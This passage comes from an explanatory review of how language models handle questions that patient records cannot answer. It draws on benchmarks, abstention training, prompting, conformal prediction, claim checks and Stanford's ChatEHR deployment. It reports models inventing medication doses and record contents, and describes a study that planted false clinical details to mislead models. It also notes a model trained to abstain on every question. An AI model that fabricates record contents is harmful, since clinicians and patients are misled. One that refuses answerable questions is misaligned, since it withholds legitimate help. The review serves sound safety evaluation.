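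Losing the instructions to truncation might explain why Mistral so often failed to give a valid reply, but Qwen3-8B had the same limit and did not fail in this way. Truncation also cannot explain the poor abstention in general. Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4-9B have windows of 128,000 tokens, enough for most of the histories, yet with the full history they abstained on only 12.9% and 12.2% of the unanswerable questions.

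### Length or near matches

A longer input can by itself lower a model's accuracy, at least on questions that have answers. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded its tests with blank space, which adds tokens but no distracting text. Accuracy fell for most models and tasks, though less for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 than for smaller open models.

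Longer text reduces accuracy more on some questions than on others. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while keeping the evidence in place. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that required combining several facts, but stayed fairly stable when the answer was a single phrase. Confirming that a record contains no dose of amlodipine is probably more like combining several facts, because the model has to consider the whole record. But neither result shows that adding irrelevant text makes a model invent answers to unanswerable questions.

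There is more direct evidence that near matches make invention more likely. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gave four models legal questions with five kinds of context that did not contain the answer. The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the context was random text. The average for all five kinds, which included plausible but insufficient passages, was 81.9%.

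*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) controls for length more carefully, because small models receive five passages in every condition and only the content varies. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and expected the model to abstain. This is weak evidence about invention, because the supplied text supports the wrong answer, so a model that copies it isn't fabricating.

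The table in *ClinTraceBench* is the best evidence that near matches in a patient's history lead models to invent answers. The facts Mem0 extracted were about a sixth as long as the whole dialogue, yet abstention accuracy was nearly the same under lenient marking, at 84.2% and 83.8%. Retrieving five visits cut the input almost in half and didn't improve accuracy either. Abstention accuracy was 93.0% with the last visit alone, which was about as long as the extracted facts.

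The content of the text therefore seems to have mattered more than its length. Retrieval and Mem0 both select text that resembles the question, so a question about a missing potassium result is likely to bring up potassium results from other dates. The last visit often contains nothing similar, so a near-miss question becomes obviously unanswerable. This fits with Joren and colleagues' earlier finding that models often answer from relevant but insufficient text.

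However, these inputs averaged under 6,000 tokens, and length could matter much more in a chart of 100,000 tokens. RIKER reaches that range, but its longer inputs also contain more near matches. In the January version, the shortest input contained 110 documents and the longest 637, all of the same three types. For a question about a missing pet deposit, the longest input therefore contained many more leases that might state one.

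Near matches can't fully explain the RIKER results, because all 11 models received the same kinds of document at 200,000 tokens and GLM 4.6 fabricated nearly seven times as often as Qwen3 Next. GLM 4.6 had not failed completely, since it could still find 58% of the single-document facts at that length. It may have stopped following the instruction to reply "unknown", or its developer may have trained it less thoroughly on very long inputs. The March study tests neither explanation. A hospital with charts of 100,000 tokens or more would have to measure fabrication at that length, because GLM 4.6's results at 32,000 tokens did not predict its fabrication rate at 200,000.

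## Can training, prompting or checking make a model say that the record is silent?

Rewarding abstention in training or offering it as an option in the prompt can fairly easily make a model abstain more often, but getting it to abstain on the right questions is much harder. Most remedies also make the model withhold some answers that it would have got right. Researchers have tried nearly all of these remedies on short questions instead of patient records.

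### Rewarding abstention in training

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for abstaining. The model writes several replies to each training question, and a program scores them. Training then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The developer's main decision is how many points each kind of reply earns.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a simple scoring scheme in training. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns a fixed amount, *a*, which the researchers varied. If the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. With *a* = 0.3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 65%. The scheme applies to training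 much the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

The researchers trained two small models on MedMCQA, the collection of Indian medical entrance questions. The table gives the results in percentages.

| Model | Points for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
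| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | Before training | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The formula explains why abstention disappeared at −0.5. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and earns −0.5 on average, so abstaining scores no better than guessing.

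The table only weakly supports Jha and colleagues' conclusion that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3-4B's right and wrong answers both fell by 17 points. With a reward of 0, its right answers fell by about 10 points and its wrong answers hardly fell. Granite learned to abstain on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for several points in any row.

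Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a reply that the model never gives. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training. With eight replies per question, only about one question in 400 would produce an abstention to reward, and after training the model never abstained. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Abstention rose to 39%, while wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

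For patient records, this scheme has the same weakness as a penalty for wrong answers on a test. It teaches a model to abstain when it is unsure, rather than when the record doesn't contain the answer.

### Rewarding abstention only when the answer is missing

*Abstain-R1* avoids that problem by labelling each training question as answerable or unanswerable. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B and fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. They then applied reinforcement learning to a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

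| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without one | −1 | 0.3 |

Let q be the chance that the question has an answer, r the chance that the model gets an answerable question right, and c the chance that its explanation of what is missing would pass. Answering scores q × r on average, and abstaining scores (1 − q)(0.3 + 0.7c) − q. If r is 0.5 and the explanation is sure to pass, abstaining scores higher when q is below 0.4. Without the one-point penalty for abstaining on an answerable question, it would score higher whenever q was below about 0.67.

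The next table shows results as percentages on the paper's own test of about 2,900 questions. Youden's J is abstention accuracy minus the false abstention rate.

| Model | Right answers | False abstentions | Abstention accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| Same, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 36.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 47.7 |
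| Trained without the penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 46.2 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.9 | 11.5 | 56.9 | 45.4 |
| Same, five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 51.2 |

On test questions from the same collections as the training questions, abstention accuracy rose by almost 59 points, while false abstentions rose by less than two. Scores rose much less on two tests that played no part in training, from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. A hospital should probably expect gains closer to these.

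Comparing Abstain-R1 with its starting model also understates how much learning to abstain hurt its performance on answerable questions. The copy trained without unanswerable questions was 10 points more accurate on the answerable ones than Abstain-R1 and almost never abstained falsely. But it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions, so changing what training rewards did change how often the model invented an answer. This is some of the causal evidence that Kalai and colleagues' argument lacked.

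A false abstention rate of 20.4% would make the model hard to use on a ward. If one question in twenty had no answer in the record and both error rates stayed the same, about 85% of the model's abstentions would be false, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore them.

Removing the penalty barely changed Youden's J, which suggests that the penalty mainly affected how readily the model abstained and did little to help it tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The worked examples mostly improved its explanations. A version without them abstained on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions with only 12.5% false abstentions, but it correctly explained what was missing 8.5% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the full version.

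### Training models to reason

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, usually by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and code. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average. Since each pair shares a starting point, the reasoning training is the likely cause.

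Giving the models more room to reason did not make them better at abstaining. When the researchers raised the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1 solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions and got worse on another. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. In some replies they supplied the missing facts themselves, as a model does when it invents a dose.

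The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a model family whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on preferred replies improved abstention on most kinds of question. But on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, the kind most like a patient record without the answer, abstention dropped sharply at the first stage, possibly because the training examples contained few such questions. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention further.

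*AbstentionBench* includes one medical set, MediQ, from which the researchers removed all information about the patient. Abstention accuracy on it was close to zero.

*Abstain-R1* reports a similar result for a larger pair of models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, abstained less often than V3 on unanswerable questions in all three tests. On Abstain-QA, R1 abstained on 9.1% of these questions, against 31.2% for V3. R1 also made fewer false abstentions on that test (0.2% against 4.3%), so part of the difference was a general readiness to answer.

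In a newer study, Machcha and colleagues report that the "thinking" mode of Qwen models slightly reduced abstention on medical questions, but their figures can't show what reasoning does. Most of the "thinking" figures equal the average of the same model's results with and without worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3-14B, for instance, abstained on 31.4% of incomplete questions without examples and 15.1% with them, and its "thinking" figure is 23.3%. Their table also covers Qwen2.5 models, which have no thinking mode.

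All the models in these comparisons are now old. GPT-5.1, a later reasoning model, abstained on 90.2% of the near-miss questions in *MedLoCoMo*, so a model trained to reason can still abstain reliably.

### Giving permission in the prompt

Prompting a model to abstain when unsure takes little effort. Before any training, Jha and colleagues added "I don't know" to the answer options and told the models to answer only if certain. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 27.3%, and its right answers from 67.5% to 65.4%. On this small test, the prompt removed more than two wrong answers for each right answer lost, a better ratio than the later training achieved.

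Worked examples in a prompt can help more than permission to abstain. The prompts in *Abstain-R1* contained five, one of them unanswerable. They raised the 3B model's abstention accuracy from 9.4% to 59.2%, but also raised false abstentions by 4.4 points. With the same examples, the ordinary 32B model had a higher Youden's J than the specially trained 3B model and answered far more questions correctly. The examples did not make the 7B model abstain more often, although its explanations improved greatly.

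*AbstentionBench* tested a system prompt (an instruction placed before every question) that described when a model should abstain. Abstention improved in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant loss of precision. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, since the prompt may make a model more cautious without helping it judge evidence.

For a patient record, "not documented" may be a better reply to offer than "I don't know", because the correct reply depends on what the record contains. Even if a model assigns a high probability to 5 mg, the correct reply is still "the letters do not give a dose" when they don't give one. None of these studies compared the two wordings. Permission to give such a reply is clearly not enough on long inputs. In the RIKER test, GLM 4.6 had instructions to reply "unknown" when the documents lacked the answer, but it still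 usually fabricated one on the longest inputs.

### A false detail planted in the text

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known clinical test of a cautionary prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*, they put invented details into short descriptions of patients and counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives "renal stormblood rebound echo" as an example of the made-up terms. This test is slightly different from measuring whether a model says that the record is silent.

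Omar and colleagues found that the rate ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompts. A cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

A planted detail is in the text, whereas the missing dose of amlodipine is not. A model that repeats "renal stormblood rebound echo" is faithful to its source but wrong about medicine. It has to treat the text as possibly wrong to avoid this error, but use only the text to avoid inventing a dose. A prompt that reduces one problem may therefore do little for the other, and an instruction to use only the supplied record could even make the model more likely to accept planted details.

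The question about why the woman's warfarin was stopped is an intermediate case. The unsupported detail is in the question rather than the letters, so the model should doubt the question and trust the letters. The fall from 66% to 44% is some reason to hope that a caution would help with such questions. But these rates don't measure whether a model told to be suspicious would also reject a rare finding that a doctor had correctly recorded.

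### Conformal prediction

A hospital could leave the model unchanged, check the model's confidence and withhold uncertain answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical way to do this, produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a tester has 19 multiple-choice questions with known answers, called the calibration set.

1. For each question, the tester takes the probability that the model assigned to the right option and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
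2. The tester sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th, counting from the lowest. Say it is 0.85. The score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps before, between and after the sorted scores. Eighteen of those gaps lie below the 18th score, so the new score has a 90% chance of being 0.85 or less.
3. For the new question, the tester keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

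Now suppose the question is about the woman's dose of amlodipine. The model assigns 55% to 5 mg, 25% to 10 mg, 10% to 2.5 mg and 10% to "not in the letters". The set contains 5 mg and 10 mg. A cautious system would abstain because more than one option remains.

If the model instead assigns 90% to 5 mg, the set contains only that dose and the system gives a fabricated answer. Conformal prediction relies on the model's probabilities, and a model can assign a high probability to a typical value even when the letters don't contain it. The 90% guarantee is also an average over questions like those in the calibration set. If only 5% of the questions were unanswerable, the set could leave out "not in the letters" every time it was the right reply, and the system could still meet its target.

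### Medical questions with a fact removed

Machcha and colleagues applied conformal prediction in MedAbstain, their test built from two collections of medical exam questions, each in versions with and without the key fact. They used 30% of the questions for calibration and 70% for testing. When conformal prediction produced larger sets of possible answers, models were generally less accurate and abstained more, so set size is of some use in predicting when a model is likely to be wrong.

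However, part of the reported rise in uncertainty comes only from lengthening the list of options. When the researchers added an abstention option, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71 in one comparison, but both sets contained every available option. The incomplete questions also kept their original answers in the key. Sets calibrated on them are therefore meant to include the exam's answer, even where a doctor would want the missing fact first.

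The models' abstention rates are more informative. The table shows these rates, as percentages, for five models working without written reasoning on AMBOSS, one of the two exam sets. "Complete" questions contain all their facts, and "incomplete" questions are missing the key fact.

| Model | No examples, complete | No examples, incomplete | With examples, complete | With examples, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
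| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 45.4 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7 | 31.4 | 2.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 29.1 |
| Phi-4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without examples, removing the key fact raised the abstention rate by less than 10 percentage points for every model tested. Qwen2.5-7B often abstained when the fact was missing, but it also abstained on more than a third of the complete questions.

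Qwen3-8B seems to distinguish incomplete questions from complete ones much better when the prompt includes four worked examples. But "abstain" was the right answer in some of the examples given with incomplete questions and in none of those given with complete questions, so the model may have copied the pattern in its examples.

Human reviewers looked at how Qwen models responded to a small sample of the incomplete questions. They thought that a clinician would abstain on 38 of the 49. The models abstained on five of those 38, and on two others where abstention was unnecessary. GPT-4.1 never abstained in any condition. The prompt may partly explain both results, because it told the models that one option was correct and asked them to do their best to choose it.

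### Quotations and claim checks

A prompt can also require the model to copy a line from the record that supports its answer. A program can then search the record for that line and reject the answer if the line isn't there. This check takes very little computation and catches invented quotations, but it misses real quotations that don't support the answer.

A model could quote "Home on amlodipine" from the March letter as evidence for "5 mg once daily". The line is real, concerns the right patient and names the right drug, but contains no dose. In a longer record, the model might quote the 5 mg dose of another tablet, or a dose that a doctor later changed. The decoys in SQuAD 2.0 worked in much the same way.

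Answers in RadQA, the set of questions about radiology reports, have to be words from the report, yet some recent models still answered about a quarter of its unanswerable questions. Requiring a quotation may help a clinician check an answer quickly, but it evidently doesn't stop a model from quoting an irrelevant line.

The program therefore has to check whether the line supports the whole claim. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) describe one method in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning*, which is unrelated to the probe study with the same main title. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and estimates whether the sentence supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The method counts a condition as missing if the evidence neither supports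 nor contradicts it strongly enough.

The system would split the claim "She takes amlodipine 5 mg once daily" into three conditions: she takes amlodipine, the dose is 5 mg, and she takes it once a day. A record entry of "Home on amlodipine" supports only the first. The paper's rule for verifying claims requires support for every critical condition, so the system would correctly report that the evidence is insufficient. Its rule for answering questions allows a "yes" if one critical condition is supported and nothing contradicts the others, so the invented dose would pass.

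The published results are poor evidence that the method works. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, the system could withhold its least confident answers. When it withheld about a fifth of its answers, the error rate among the rest was slightly higher for all six models than when it answered everything. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 62.5% to 66.3%. The paper reports that abstention often halved the error rate, but the system would have to withhold far more answers to achieve that.

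On the other test, SciFact, the system scored 100% with the evidence check switched off by giving every claim the same noncommittal label. The answer key apparently had that label for every claim too. If so, the test can't show whether the system distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones.

Checking claims one at a time is still sensible. Fox and colleagues found that judges looking for omissions did much better when they gave a separate verdict on each fact than when they gave one overall score. To catch fabrications, the list of facts would have to come from the model's reply instead of the source.

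### From short questions to long records

Researchers have developed the training methods almost entirely on short texts. Jha and colleagues limited their prompts to 256 tokens, while the median emergency chart in Wisconsin is about 380 times that length. *Abstain-R1* covers short questions, MedAbstain covers exam questions, and the claim checker used research abstracts and selected sentences. The longest documents in *AbstentionBench* are computer-science papers. Omar and colleagues used brief patient descriptions.

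Most of the remedies tested on long patient histories change the model's input, through retrieval or a store of extracted facts like those in *MedLoCoMo*. None of these studies combined such a change with abstention training or a claim check, although the methods are compatible.

Claim checking may get worse as a record grows. The method above uses the highest support score that any sentence in the record gives a claim, so adding sentences can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one irrelevant sentence in 1,000 as support, and its mistakes are independent. With 10 sentences, it would have about a 1% chance of accepting a fabricated dose. The median Wisconsin chart has nearly 5,000 sentences, assuming 12 words per sentence, and the chance would be over 99%.

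Checking only the line that the model quotes would avoid this problem, because the number of comparisons would no longer depend on the length of the record. But this would work only when the model finds an answer. If it replies that the record doesn't give a dose, it has no line to quote, and a person or program still has to search the whole record to check.

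## How do the newest models do, and do test scores carry over to real patient records?

Published clinical tests lag behind the models that a hospital can buy. The results from *MedLoCoMo*, *ClinTraceBench* and the RadQA experiment cover models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so they can't show how often the newer models would invent a dose that two discharge letters don't contain. The evidence on how the newest Claude and GPT models handle missing information comes from their developers' own reports.

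### What the developers report

The most relevant result is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Another Claude model probed each model for bad behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored the transcripts. One score measured "input hallucination", which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models.

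Inventing a dose of amlodipine and misreading "no diabetes" as diabetes would both count as input hallucination. The score also isn't a rate that a hospital could use, because the judge scored nearly every session on every measure, even where the problem was unlikely to come up. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

In a less encouraging result from the same document, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions with no documents attached, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can apparently become more faithful to the files it receives while also becoming more likely to guess from memory. Neither result shows whether such a model would stick to an attached file or guess when the file lacks the answer.

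Anthropic has published rates for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of that model's system card, the company used 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. An example would be "Summarise the attached discharge letter" with no letter attached. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, failing on about 31 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided it 80.8% of the time, failing on about 96. Mythos Preview did worse on questions with false premises, such as the one about why the woman's warfarin was stopped, and handled 80.0% of them honestly.

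A missing attachment should be easier to notice than a missing dose in a letter that names the drug. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with missing attachments (80.8%) than on *ClinTraceBench*'s unanswerable questions when given the whole dialogue (74.7%). Strict marking may have lowered the clinical score, and one model is too few to show whether scores on one kind of test predict scores on the other.

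OpenAI says that when instructions are unclear, GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at using context to fill in routine gaps, and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. The claim doesn't cover patient records, but a model could treat a missing amlodipine dose as a routine gap and fill in a typical one, so a hospital would want to test for this.

Both companies also report scores on HealthBench, which grades replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors. HealthBench does not measure whether a model declines to answer when a patient record lacks the information. OpenAI revised Astra's published HealthBench scores in September because it had misconfigured the original test.

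Even these results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9, ten weeks after the system card for 5.1.

### BRIE and the problem of omissions

Real notes are messier than the dialogues in *MedLoCoMo* and *ClinTraceBench*. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* introduces BRIE, a test built from 63,878 de-identified notes on 68 Stanford patients. The median patient had 400 notes and one had 9,319. Each question is one a doctor might ask while admitting the patient, and it must be answered from earlier notes.

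A language model first extracted facts from those notes and removed duplicates. Gemini 2.5 Pro then received the facts and the doctor's admission note, and wrote questions that the facts could answer. Fifteen physicians checked the 675 results, with two reviewers for each. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart, but only 73.3% of the questions realistically phrased. The researchers kept 508 questions that were clinically relevant and for which at least one reviewer found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant. This rule is fairly lenient, since the other reviewer may have found a fault.

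The researchers tested nine models with five ways of supplying the record. They measured *fact recall*, the share of the facts in the approved answer that also appeared in the model's reply. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.78, when it received as many recent notes as fit in its context window. The worst combination of model and method scored 0.28.

Some of these apparent omissions were reasonable choices about what to include. For 87 questions, physicians approved other valid interpretations, each with its own answer. Scoring each reply against the answer it matched best raised recall by 0.12 on average, but the replies still left out many facts.

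Invented facts were much rarer. The replies contained a lot of material that was not in the approved answers, so the researchers checked the replies to a sample of 50 queries against the patient records. They found that 99.2% of the facts in those replies were faithful to the record. If errors are independent, a reply with ten facts would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact.

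The paper concludes that these systems fail mainly by omission, not hallucination. The evidence supports this well for questions that have answers. But every BRIE question has at least one supporting fact, so the model always has something true to report. The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do if the notes contained no answer. In the RIKER test, for example, Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts but still fabricated often.

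Omissions also matter because a clinician can assume that the missing information isn't in the record. When researchers asked for a patient's most recent bone marrow biopsy, Opus 4.7 with the recent notes contradicted itself about whether there had been one, even though the report was in the text it had received. GPT-5.4 could not find the original plan for another patient's atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, because the note was too old to fit in the context window.

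For 63 questions, some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. On these, average recall fell by 0.16 when the models received as many recent notes as would fit, and by 0.25 when the researchers capped the input at 180,000 tokens. Recall did not fall significantly when software selected passages by similarity of meaning, a method that also used 69% fewer tokens on average. But every method, including this one, found fewer of the facts on questions that combined several visits than on questions with a single source.

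### EHRNote-ChatQA and finding the source

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the parts of a patient record that support an answer, a skill clinicians need when they check a reply. It uses real discharge summaries of 967 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, with one to five summaries per patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a conversation of linked questions about each patient. Each of the 8,036 questions about the patient's care is followed by a question about which sections of which summaries support the answer. Eleven physicians and a nurse reviewed the questions, with one reviewer per patient.

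Every question is multiple choice with five options, one of which is always correct, so the test has no unanswerable questions. Some of the wrong options are details that are plausible for the patient but appear nowhere in the summaries, and choosing one resembles fabrication. The main scores don't separate those choices from misreadings.

The table gives results in percentages for six of the 24 models. The last column shows the share of conversations in which the model got every answer and every source right.

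| Model | Right answer | Right source | Both right | Whole conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.9 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 95.9 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.9 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 88.1 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 88.8 | 59.1 | 53.6 | 2.5 |

Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.4 would answer about 983 correctly but choose the wrong source for 109 of them. Some of those choices wouldn't mislead anyone, because some wrong options contain all the necessary sections plus irrelevant ones. A small model such as Qwen3 4B would send the clinician to the wrong page more often.

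Most of the drop in the last column comes from requiring the model to get every pair of questions in a conversation right. An average conversation has 8.3 pairs. If GPT-5.4 got each pair right 87.4% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get about 33% of conversations entirely right. The actual figure was 38.5%.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors carry over from one question to the next. Across the models, accuracy averaged 83.3% after a right answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. The wrong options were partly designed to continue earlier mistakes, so some carry-over is likely. But confusing notes would also lead a model to make several errors in a row for the same patient, even if no error caused the next.

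More notes made the questions harder. Average accuracy on the questions about care was 8.9 points lower for patients with five summaries than for those with one. Even five summaries is a small record compared with the hundreds of notes in BRIE.

### A record assistant in daily use

Stanford's hospitals have put a tool of this kind, ChatEHR, into routine use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chat window inside the record system. Clinicians choose which types of data to load and from what period, then type a question. Stanford offered the tool to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and held more than 23,000 sessions.

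The developers' system prompt told the model to use only the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge. If the answer was missing, the model was to explain that it was either not in the data or possibly outside the chosen period. This wording is better than "not documented" because the model may have received only part of the record.

But the evidence for the prompt is thin. The team compared three versions on five questions about each of ten patients, and a physician scored the replies for accuracy and usefulness. The questions covered diagnosis, interpreting findings and planning treatment, and none were about missing information.

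The published error rates are for summaries. Shah and colleagues analysed 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations between September and December 2025. They found an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary, which had no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim of either kind. If the sample was representative, clinicians received about 5,200 hallucinated statements in summaries over those 12 weeks.

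Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the unsupported statements, and the method could have inflated the totals. For each piece of a summary, software retrieved up to 200 similar 500-character passages from the record, and Gemini checked only those for support. A true statement would count as unsupported if the software missed the right passage. The instructions also ruled out support that depended on outside knowledge, so "she probably has high blood pressure, since she takes amlodipine" could have counted as unsupported.

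The judge could also have missed real errors. The researchers reviewed some output by hand during the pilot, and most of the mistakes they found were about the order of events, numbers, who had done what, or the purpose of a care plan. They do not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge about a claim. The method also could not detect omissions, because it checked only what the summary contained.

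The study's judge was instructed to rate the worst harm that each unedited summary could cause, on a scale from none to death, but the paper doesn't report the ratings. It also doesn't report whether any patients were harmed.

The study's largest gap on fabricated answers is that it did not measure errors in question answering. By one classification, 42.3% of queries were questions and 30.6% were requests for summaries. One of the paper's examples is "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?", which would test abstention well if the notes never mentioned chemotherapy. The only measure of quality for answers to such questions was the users' own ratings. About 5% of users gave ratings, and 77.3% of those for question answering were positive. A clinician might well have rated an answer positively even if it contained a plausible but invented dose.

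Other hospitals are trying similar tools. Shah and colleagues cite a one-month pilot with 28 physicians at a European university hospital as a demonstration that the technology works inside a record system.

### Copied notes and outside records

Test-makers usually know whether the text contains the answer, and they assume that an answer in the text is right. On a ward, clinicians may not know whether the record contains the answer, and an answer in the record may be wrong. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, so an outdated statement can appear many times under recent dates. BRIE's designers removed the duplicates before writing questions and kept only the latest mention of each fact, but they gave the models the notes with the copies included.

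Suppose the woman's hospital notes still listed "amlodipine 5 mg", copied forward for years after her GP raised the dose to 10 mg. A model that answered "5 mg" would match the record but give the wrong dose. Even a model with a perfect fabrication score could make this error.

The opposite problem is that an answer can seem to be missing when it is in another system. A pathologist at Stanford had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without reaching a specific diagnosis. ChatEHR then found an earlier cancer diagnosis from outside the hospital, which led to a definitive diagnosis. Just over half of ChatEHR sessions used outside records, and only a third used every available type of data. In the other two-thirds, an answer could seem to be missing because the clinician had not loaded the data that contained it.

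### From a fabrication rate to invented answers

The number of invented answers depends on the fabrication rate and on how often clinicians ask unanswerable questions. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable and f is the fabrication rate, then

invented answers per 1,000 questions = 1,000 × u × f.

GPT-5.1 had a fabrication rate of about 10% on *MedLoCoMo*. The table shows what that rate would mean for different shares of unanswerable questions and includes a much worse model for comparison.

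| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Invented answers per 1,000, at a 10% fabrication rate | Invented answers per 1,000, at a 50% fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, as in *MedLoCoMo* | 33 | 167 |
| 23.9%, as in *ClinTraceBench* | 24 | 120 |
| 5% | 5 | 25 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 |

The better model would invent 33 answers if questions were unanswerable as often as they are in *MedLoCoMo*, while the worse model would invent only 25 on a ward where 5% were unanswerable. A model's fabrication rate alone therefore isn't enough for a hospital to estimate how many invented answers it would see.

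Shah and colleagues don't report what share of Stanford's questions had no answer. RadQA's 28.5% is a rough guide, since nobody designed its questions to be unanswerable, but a full record would contain answers to more questions than a single radiology report would. The share also depends on the user's settings, because loading only the last month of notes makes more questions unanswerable.

About 100 people at Stanford use ChatEHR each day, and each sends about three queries. If 42.3% of those queries are questions, users ask 1,000 questions in about eight days. If the model invented answers to 10% of the unanswerable questions, users would receive 5 invented answers per 1,000 questions if 5% were unanswerable, and about 29 if the unanswerable share were the same as RadQA's. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happens at Stanford.

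The fabrication rate may also be different on real patient records. Test-makers write near-miss questions to be difficult, so a model might do better on the gaps that clinicians find by chance. It might do worse on a very long chart, as GLM 4.6 did on the longest inputs in RIKER.

### Whether anyone checks

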